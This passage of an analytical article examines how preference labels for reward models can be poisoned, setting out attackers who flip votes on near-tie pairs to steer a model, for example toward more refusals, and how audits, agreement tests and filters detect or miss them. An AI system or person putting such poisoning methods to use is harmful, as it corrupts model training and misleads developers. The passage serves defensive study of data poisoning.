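Now the more informative labels are also easier to verify. In the last row, a single honest vote will usually move the model's prediction from 0.5 to about 0.9. A false vote against the popular response would move it equally far in the wrong direction, but an honest second annotator would contradict that vote 95 percent of the time.

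The trade-off returns once the model has a fairly good estimate of each reward difference. If its remaining uncertainty about d has a small standard deviation, σ, the expected gain is approximately

½ σ² p(1 − p).

For two pairs with the same σ, the closer one is more informative, by exactly the factor in the Fisher information. If their predicted probabilities are the same instead, the pair with the larger σ is more informative. The objection is therefore strongest early in training, when the model hasn't yet learned many things that people agree on. As it learns them, a larger share of the pairs it is still uncertain about will be ones people disagree on.

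### How well reward models separate the two

Many reward models output a single score for each response, so a small difference between two scores could mean that people are divided or that the model has little relevant data. According to the survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), newer models that predict a spread of rewards capture ambiguity in human judgements, while those that keep a range of possible weights capture uncertainty from limited data. Selecting pairs by expected gain requires estimates of both.

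*RewardUQ* (2026) compared four ways of estimating a model's lack of knowledge. Two train several copies of part of the model and measure how much their scores differ, a third randomly switches off parts of one model, and the fourth calculates a range of plausible weights for the final layer. No method was consistently best. The underlying model's size and earlier training mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers attribute the smaller gains from larger models to overconfidence. The test data recorded only one winner per pair, so the experiment couldn't show whether the methods confused lack of knowledge with disagreement among people.

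The fourth method also left out the factor p(1 − p) when estimating uncertainty about the weights, because recalculating it after every update would be too slow for active learning. It therefore treated close and clear pairs as equally informative if their feature differences were the same size.

Evidence on whether reward models can predict disagreement is mixed. The models that Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained to predict a spread of scores identified divided pairs only somewhat better than guessing. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that a model with a more flexible range of outputs more often predicted scores with several separate peaks for responses on which annotators disagreed more. Separate peaks could help a developer distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one, but a model that shows this pattern can still be wrong about many individual pairs.

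Results for images are less encouraging. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) found only a weak match between the images that divide people and those that divide models. In some closely related classes, the models agreed unanimously on images that people disagreed about. Preferences may behave differently, but models won't necessarily be uncertain about the same cases as people.

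Collecting several labels per pair gives a model direct evidence of disagreement. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) used four datasets with multiple labels per pair to train reward models on the share of annotators who chose each response. An attacker can fake this evidence, because a dishonest vote that splits the labels on a pair with a clearly better response teaches the model that people are divided.

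For now, a developer who selects pairs by expected gain should get fewer real ties than one who selects pairs with the smallest reward differences, but may still get some.

### What it costs to settle a pair by voting

A developer can also ask more people about the same pair. Suppose the aim is for the majority of the votes to match the majority of honest annotators 95 percent of the time. The share of votes for the popular response has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of votes, and p has to be about 1.64 standard errors above one half. Solving for n gives

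n ≈ 2.7 × 4p(1 − p) / (2p − 1)².

The number of votes needed is therefore about 2.7 times the ratio of information to verifiability. The formula is rough for small numbers of votes, but an exact calculation gives one vote at p = 0.95 and nine at p = 0.75. The developer would need about 65 votes at p = 0.6, about 270 at p = 0.55, and almost 1,700 for the two birthday messages, where p is 0.52.

No number of votes settles an exact tie, because there is no majority to find. Zhao and Jun exclude this case from their guarantees by assuming that every pair has a nonzero reward difference.

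Repeated voting soon requires an impractical number of votes. If a tenth of the 40,476 pairs in Nvidia's dataset had a p of 0.55, settling them would take about 1.1 million votes, but the whole project collected at most about 200,000. Gooding and Mansoor report that in the older project on summaries, taking the most common answer from three annotators raised agreement from 72 to 77 percent.

These figures assume that every voter is honest. Suppose 3 percent of the votes come from attackers who always oppose the response most honest voters prefer. On a pair where p is 0.55, that response gets about 53.4 percent of the votes, and the developer needs about 600 votes instead of 270. If p is 0.51, its share falls to 49.5 percent, so collecting more votes makes the wrong answer look more certain.

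Even a reliable majority doesn't show who voted honestly, because a single vote on a near-tie is weak evidence about the voter. But repeated labeling improves the estimate of p, which the likelihood-ratio test needs, and reduces one attacker's influence on the result.

### Training on pairs that divide people

If near-ties are so informative, training only on them might work best. In 2023, Gooding and Mansoor tested something close to this on the summary data. They built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a balanced range, and one selected at random. They then trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 randomly chosen comparisons.

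The balanced set produced the most accurate model and the low-agreement set clearly the worst. The researchers also measured how closely the models' scores correlated with expert ratings of news summaries. For selection of important content, the correlation was 0.74 for the balanced set, 0.51 for the high-agreement set and 0.09 for the low-agreement set. The high-agreement set did best on factual consistency, at 0.75 compared with 0.35 for the balanced set. When the researchers used the reward models to train a small summarising model, the balanced set again gave the best results and the low-agreement set the worst.

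The random test comparisons probably favoured training sets with a similar mix. The random and balanced sets were also very similar, because few comparisons had enough repeated labels to choose from. The poor result for low-agreement comparisons is harder to dismiss, since it appeared in nearly every test.

This is consistent with the Fisher information, because many pairs of summaries that divide annotators probably differ little in their features, which reduces the information in each label. Exact ties alone also can't show whether people like or dislike a feature. Suppose people are evenly split between a message that is half a unit warmer and one that is a unit funnier. The model can learn that warmth counts for twice as much as humour, but the split would be the same if people disliked both. A few clear pairs would show that warmth is good, and the close pairs could then show how much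 humour makes up for a lack of warmth.

Later work gives developers more reason to value clear preferences. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a family of reward models, reports that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led early versions to rely on superficial cues such as text format. Verified labels and clear annotation rules improved results on every benchmark used. But the paper also reports that the pairs in several test sets had a strong preference signal, which makes the benchmarks a weaker test of how well the models handle close pairs.

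Zhao and Jun's results suggest that choosing close pairs carefully can still help. They used their reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and two larger reward models generally scored these picks higher than those from the other selection methods, though some differences were small enough to be chance. The results don't show how much a more accurate reward model improves the language model trained with it, or therefore how much a developer would lose by giving up some of the closest pairs to make the labels easier to audit.

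## Telling an attacker from an honest minority

With enough labels on suitable pairs, an auditor can prove that an annotator consistently leans one way. But that lean does not establish the annotator's motive, which usually determines whether they deserve removal.

### Three annotators who always choose caution

Someone asks a chatbot whether they can drink a glass of wine while taking a common painkiller. One response gives a direct answer, and the other recommends asking a pharmacist first. Suppose honest annotators split evenly on pairs like this, but three people each choose the more cautious response on all 30 ties they see. One is a former nurse who thinks chatbots should never guess about medicine. Another labels at night after a day job and finds the cautious response easier to approve when tired. The third takes money from someone who wants the model to refuse more questions.

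Someone who always chooses caution is about a billion times more likely to produce each record than someone with no preference. But the nurse, the tired annotator and the paid annotator would all cast the same votes, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1, even after 3,000 labels.

The auditor can then use only how common each type of annotator was to begin with. Suppose a pool of 1,000 annotators includes 50 who always choose caution from conviction, 50 who always choose the direct response from conviction, 20 who always choose caution because they are tired, and one who always chooses it for pay. The other 879 are indifferent. After 30 ties, only the 71 who always choose caution remain under suspicion, and each has a 1 in 71 chance of being the paid one.

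Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat behaviour as the product of what a person wants and a "planner" that turns wants into actions. With a suitable planner, any set of wants fits any behaviour. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because reversing both the wants and the planner gives the same behaviour and an explanation of similar complexity. A vote for caution could come from someone who likes caution, or from someone who dislikes it and votes for what they dislike.

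The theorem alone would imply that no one can ever know another person's motives. But Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree in their judgements of each other, which suggests they share assumptions about how others think. An auditor also needs assumptions from outside the data, for example that few people vote against their own taste unless they gain from it.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers labellers who misreport their preferences to steer the model toward what they want. It models a dishonest labeller as someone who answers according to preferences other than their own. Under this definition, the labels have exactly the same distribution as those of an honest person who holds those preferences. The paper does not define dishonesty as flipping individual labels, partly because a flip could also correct a noisy label.

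An agreement audit doesn't help, since it can score a sincere dissenter like the nurse below an attacker who is dishonest only on ties.

Changing the conditions can reveal more than collecting further labels of the same kind.

| Check | Conviction | Fatigue | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| More ties under the same conditions | Cautious | Cautious | Cautious |
| Ties after a week's rest | Cautious | Mixed | Cautious |
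| Payment and account records | Nothing unusual | Nothing unusual | Possible link to a sponsor |

The auditor could tell the tired annotator from the other two by having all three label again after a rest. The auditor needs evidence from outside the labels to tell the nurse from the paid annotator.

### Annotators who agree too often

If several attackers work together, their votes may match more often than honest votes would. Two indifferent annotators voting independently on an exact tie agree half the time, so they have about a one in a billion chance of agreeing on 30 ties in a row. A pool of 1,000 such annotators contains 499,500 pairs, and the chance that at least one pair matches on all 30 ties is less than 1 in 2,000. An auditor can check for these matches without naming a trait.

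The test assumes that honest annotators vote independently on any given pair of responses, which is false if they share a taste. In the pool of 1,000, the 71 annotators who always choose the cautious response form 2,485 pairs of annotators with perfectly matching votes, and the 50 who always choose the direct one form another 1,225, for a total of 3,710 without any coordination.

An auditor can allow for a taste that two labelers are known to share by checking how often they agree on pairs where it makes no difference. If they share only a preference for caution, they should agree on about half of the close comparisons between equally cautious responses. If they agree on nearly all of them, one person may be running both accounts. This check wouldn't expose two attackers who coordinate only on caution, and it could flag honest people who share several tastes because of their culture or their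 employer's training.

Annotators' labels can also match because they use the same chatbot. The journalist Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that companies have fired contractors on OpenAI projects for having AI do their work. Two contractors who asked the same model to choose for them would often give the same answers, without knowing each other or trying to influence the training.

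Detecting collusion in academic peer review is a similar problem. Reviewers often bid for the papers they want to review, and colluders can bid for each other's. *CABAL* (2026) simulated this with 140 reviewers and found that detectors often confused collusion with a shared field of expertise. Stricter filtering of the bids identified colluders more precisely but found only a few of them. Smaller groups are also harder to detect. In *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026), individual tests generally needed about 50 colluders for near-perfect detection, while a combination of tests needed about 20.

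### Finding a group from agreement rates

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) develops a more systematic correlation test. The test uses the rates at which each pair of annotators agrees (here, the "second-order moments"). It assumes honest annotators follow the Dawid-Skene model, so their errors are independent once the right answer is known.

A simple case shows why this helps. Suppose each question has two possible answers and each annotator has a single accuracy, a. Define skill as s = 2a − 1, which is 0 for a guesser and 1 for someone who is always right. Two honest annotators then agree with probability

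(1 + s₁s₂) / 2.

Two annotators who are each right 80 percent of the time should agree on 68 percent of comparisons if their mistakes are independent. If they agree every time, they are making the same mistakes. Sixty annotators have 1,770 pairwise agreement rates but only 60 accuracies, so the agreement rates of honest annotators are tightly constrained.

In the full model, an annotator's accuracy can depend on the right answer. With K possible answers, each annotator's row in the table of agreement rates is then a weighted sum of the same K² basic rows, or four for a two-way choice. The method works as follows:

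1. Calculate how often each two annotators agree on the items they both labelled.
2. Separate the table into a part that fits the simple pattern and a remainder.
3. Sort the annotators into two groups according to whose rows can be built from whose.
4. Decide which group is honest, either because it includes an annotator the auditor trusts or because it is larger.

The last step is necessary because the agreement rates don't show which group is honest. Choosing the larger group works only if most annotators are honest, while relying on a trusted annotator can work even when most are not.

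Traganitis and Giannakis tested a method for detecting colluders in a simulation with 60 annotators and 5,000 items, each with three possible answers. The method identified colluders almost perfectly when they gave the same wrong answer on the items they attacked and the right answer on all others. When colluders made up 30 percent of the pool, attacked only a few items and imitated ordinary human error on the rest, the method put all annotators in one group and detected no colluders. An attack confined to close comparisons resembles that case.

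The model's assumption about honest annotators also fails on exact ties. These have no right answer, so everyone has a skill of zero, and the model predicts that any two honest people will agree half the time. But the nurse and others who share her conviction agree with each other every time, which contradicts that prediction just as a conspiracy would. She and the paid annotator vote identically, so their agreement rates with everyone else are identical, and any method based on those rates has to treat them alike.

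The method also requires annotators to label many of the same items. If Nvidia's annotators had each labelled 25 randomly chosen pairs out of 40,476, any two would have shared about 0.015 pairs on average. A developer who wanted to use correlation tests would have to deliberately assign the same pairs to multiple annotators.

### When tired people lean the same way

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose an audit for biases that come from working conditions. They define a rater's state as current mood, attention and emotional control, as opposed to lasting traits such as culture or belief. If strain changes what people prefer, their labels will partly reflect that strain. Annotators who share an employer, a schedule and the same distressing material may all shift in the same direction.

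If a fraction f of labels come from people under strain, and strain raises their chance of choosing a certain kind of response by δ, the overall share for that kind of response rises by fδ. In one of the paper's illustrations, f is 0.20 and δ is 0.15, which moves an exact tie from 50 to 53 percent. In a pool of 1,000, sixty attackers who always voted for that kind of response would produce the same shift.

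A reward model that fits the 53 percent exactly learns a reward difference of about 0.12. Later training can amplify this difference. With a penalty strength β of 0.1, the ideal language model would multiply the odds of the favoured response by about 3.3.

Shared conditions also make the data less informative than they look. For groups of n annotators whose votes have a correlation of ρ, the variance of an average grows by a factor of

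1 + (n − 1)ρ.

With groups of 200 and a correlation of only 0.1, this factor is 20.9, so 1,000 annotators provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. On an exact tie, the standard error of the vote share rises from 1.6 percentage points to 7.2, so chance could easily produce a three-point shift that might have looked suspicious. These values are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that nobody has directly measured the correlation among preference annotators.

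They make five predictions:

- Annotators' preference for unconditional validation grows with their exposure to distressing material.
- Models trained on such labels validate users most on prompts about trauma and loneliness, and least on factual questions.
- Models trained with different annotators and working conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
- Affected models offer more validation, relative to advice or resources, when users are in distress.
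- On prompts at the border between safety and emotional support, they are more likely to engage than to refuse.

The last prediction is nearly the opposite of the tired annotator's tendency towards caution. That makes it hard to guess which way fatigue would shift the labels, so an auditor should measure its effect.

The framework is a hypothesis that no annotator data supports yet. Only the prediction about exposure concerns annotators directly, and testing it requires companies' private records. The proposed public audit compares models' responses to 200 prompts in four categories, with at least five responses per prompt from each model. A planned pilot would use three versions of one open model to check whether the measurements are reliable, but it couldn't show what caused any differences.

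A company with timestamps could still use the idea. Suppose an annotator judges 200 ties at the start of their shifts and 200 at the end, and chooses caution on 50 percent of the first group and 65 percent of the second. The difference is about three standard errors, which is fairly good evidence that working conditions contribute. If several colleagues drift at the same time, the auditor should check for a change in instructions or a run of upsetting prompts before suspecting collusion.

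### What removing suspects costs

An auditor who can't identify the paid annotator might remove everyone with the same voting pattern. In the pool of 1,000, honest and rested annotators split evenly between caution and directness. The table shows the share of votes for caution under three policies, with one paid annotator and with 100. In the second case, the additional 99 replace indifferent annotators.

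| Policy | 1 paid annotator | 100 paid annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everyone | 51% | 56% |
| Remove everyone who always chooses caution | 47% | 47% |
| Keep that group but count it as 50 people | 50% | 50% |

If there is one paid annotator, removal turns an error of one point into an error of three points in the other direction, and 50 people lose their work for holding an honest opinion. If there are 100 paid annotators, removal halves the error. Whether removal helps therefore depends on the number of attackers, which the auditor may not know.

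Counting the group at its honest size corrects the vote in both cases without accusing anyone. That size is hard to learn because attackers would inflate any estimate based on the labels under audit, so the estimate has to come from another source, such as an independent survey.

Experiments with careless annotators also suggest restraint. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three common filters on two sets of opinion data. Earlier researchers had used attention checks and other evidence to identify "spammers", who gave low-quality answers. Spammers made up 19 of 123 annotators in one dataset, about harmful language, and 40 of 207 in the other, a survey of crowd workers.

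On the language data, the filters worked best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2 to 4 percent of annotators. On the survey, no filter ever classified people more accurately than removing nobody did. As the filters removed more people, the average answer eventually moved away from that of the genuine annotators. Most spammers' answers resembled genuine ones. The few spammers who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, but the filters were better at catching random answers.

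These results come from only two datasets, and spammers who want quick money may behave differently from attackers. But attackers have more reason to look genuine, so filters would probably do no better against them. Fleisig and colleagues recommend also using evidence such as time spent on each task and answers to test questions. Time records might expose a rushed worker, but an attacker can take as long as anyone else.

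### Removing inconsistent annotators

The case for removal is stronger when an annotator seems to have no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such people in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. One PRISM participant rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. In PluriHarms, where people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, one annotator gave 100 to a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another such request that was worded differently.

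The researchers counted two ratings of similar material by the same person as inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart. By this measure, 20 percent of the comparisons in PRISM and 36 percent in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The PluriHarms figure is too high, because four of the seven prompt pairs differed in ways that should affect the rating. On the three pairs the researchers considered equivalent, ratings differed by more than 15 points 29 percent of the time.

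To study the effect on group verdicts, they used another measure, the inconsistency ratio. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, and the researchers kept only the themes on which all three agreed. For each annotator and each theme with at least five rated prompts, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of ratings within the theme / expected variance in random sets of the same person's ratings.

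A ratio well below 1 means that the person's ratings vary less across prompts on one theme than across prompts in general. A ratio near 1 suggests that the theme makes little difference to their ratings.

The researchers then split the annotators at the median ratio. The half with lower ratios rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average, and across annotators the ratio correlated at −0.65 with average harm rating. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, though the paper's abstract describes them as the shift caused by filtering. If both halves gave equal numbers of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

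The effect of filtering on majority verdicts is also less clear than the headline figure suggests. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The paper reports that filtering changed 18.6 percent of verdicts, which matches the sum of those two counts if there were about 150 prompts. In that case, removing the less consistent half changed only about 11 percent.

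Even the smaller effects would matter to a developer, but they don't show that filtering improves the verdicts. The ratio can penalise careful judgement. Someone who rates mild privacy questions at 20 and serious ones at 90 has a high variance within the theme, while someone who rates every privacy question at 85 has none. The filter may therefore favour people who condemn whole topics, which would help explain why the consistent half was stricter.

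The ratios also varied smoothly across annotators, without separate clusters of good and bad ones, so there was no natural cut-off. Age, education, politics and psychological measures explained little of the variation. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting by consistency would improve a reward model.

### Whether to keep dissenters

The argument for removing dissenters is that votes that consistently lean one way don't average out. Some dissenters may also be careless, misled by instructions or dishonest, and their votes could stay in the data indefinitely if removing them required proof of motive. The argument for keeping dissenters is that a preference dataset should represent people's preferences, including the nurse's. A filter that removes people for disagreeing would overstate how much annotators agree and leave the minority's preferences out of the model.

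The case for keeping dissenting annotators is stronger when the only evidence against them is that their labels lean one way on near-ties, because the labels alone can't show that they did anything wrong. Removal makes more sense when independent evidence also suggests an attack, such as payments from a sponsor or several accounts under one person's control. Between these extremes, a developer can limit how much any one account contributes or collect more labels from other people. Both measures harm an honest dissenter much less than dismissal.

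Companies do act on patterns, at least when they suspect annotators of using AI. Cox quotes an internal document that instructs reviewers on OpenAI projects to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". The document also forbids reviewers to tell annotators why they are suspected, since that would help others avoid detection. This secrecy protects the audit but makes it harder for an honest annotator to answer the accusation.

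### Documented sabotage

There seems to be no publicly documented case of an annotator flipping close comparisons to steer a language model in a chosen direction. The nearest is an anonymous contractor's account to Cox of working on models for several AI companies. The contractor sometimes chose at random and sometimes picked the worst response to sabotage the training, but doubted that it made much difference because hundreds of other people were rating too.

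The account rests on the contractor's own word. It shows that someone with access to the work can have a motive other than pay, but choosing the worst response is crude sabotage because it reverses the labels on clear pairs, where agreement audits and gold questions work best, and doesn't favour any particular trait.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that targeted flipping is rare. A company that found a case would have little reason to publicise it, and an attacker who kept to near-ties might never leave enough evidence for the company to be sure the flips were malicious.
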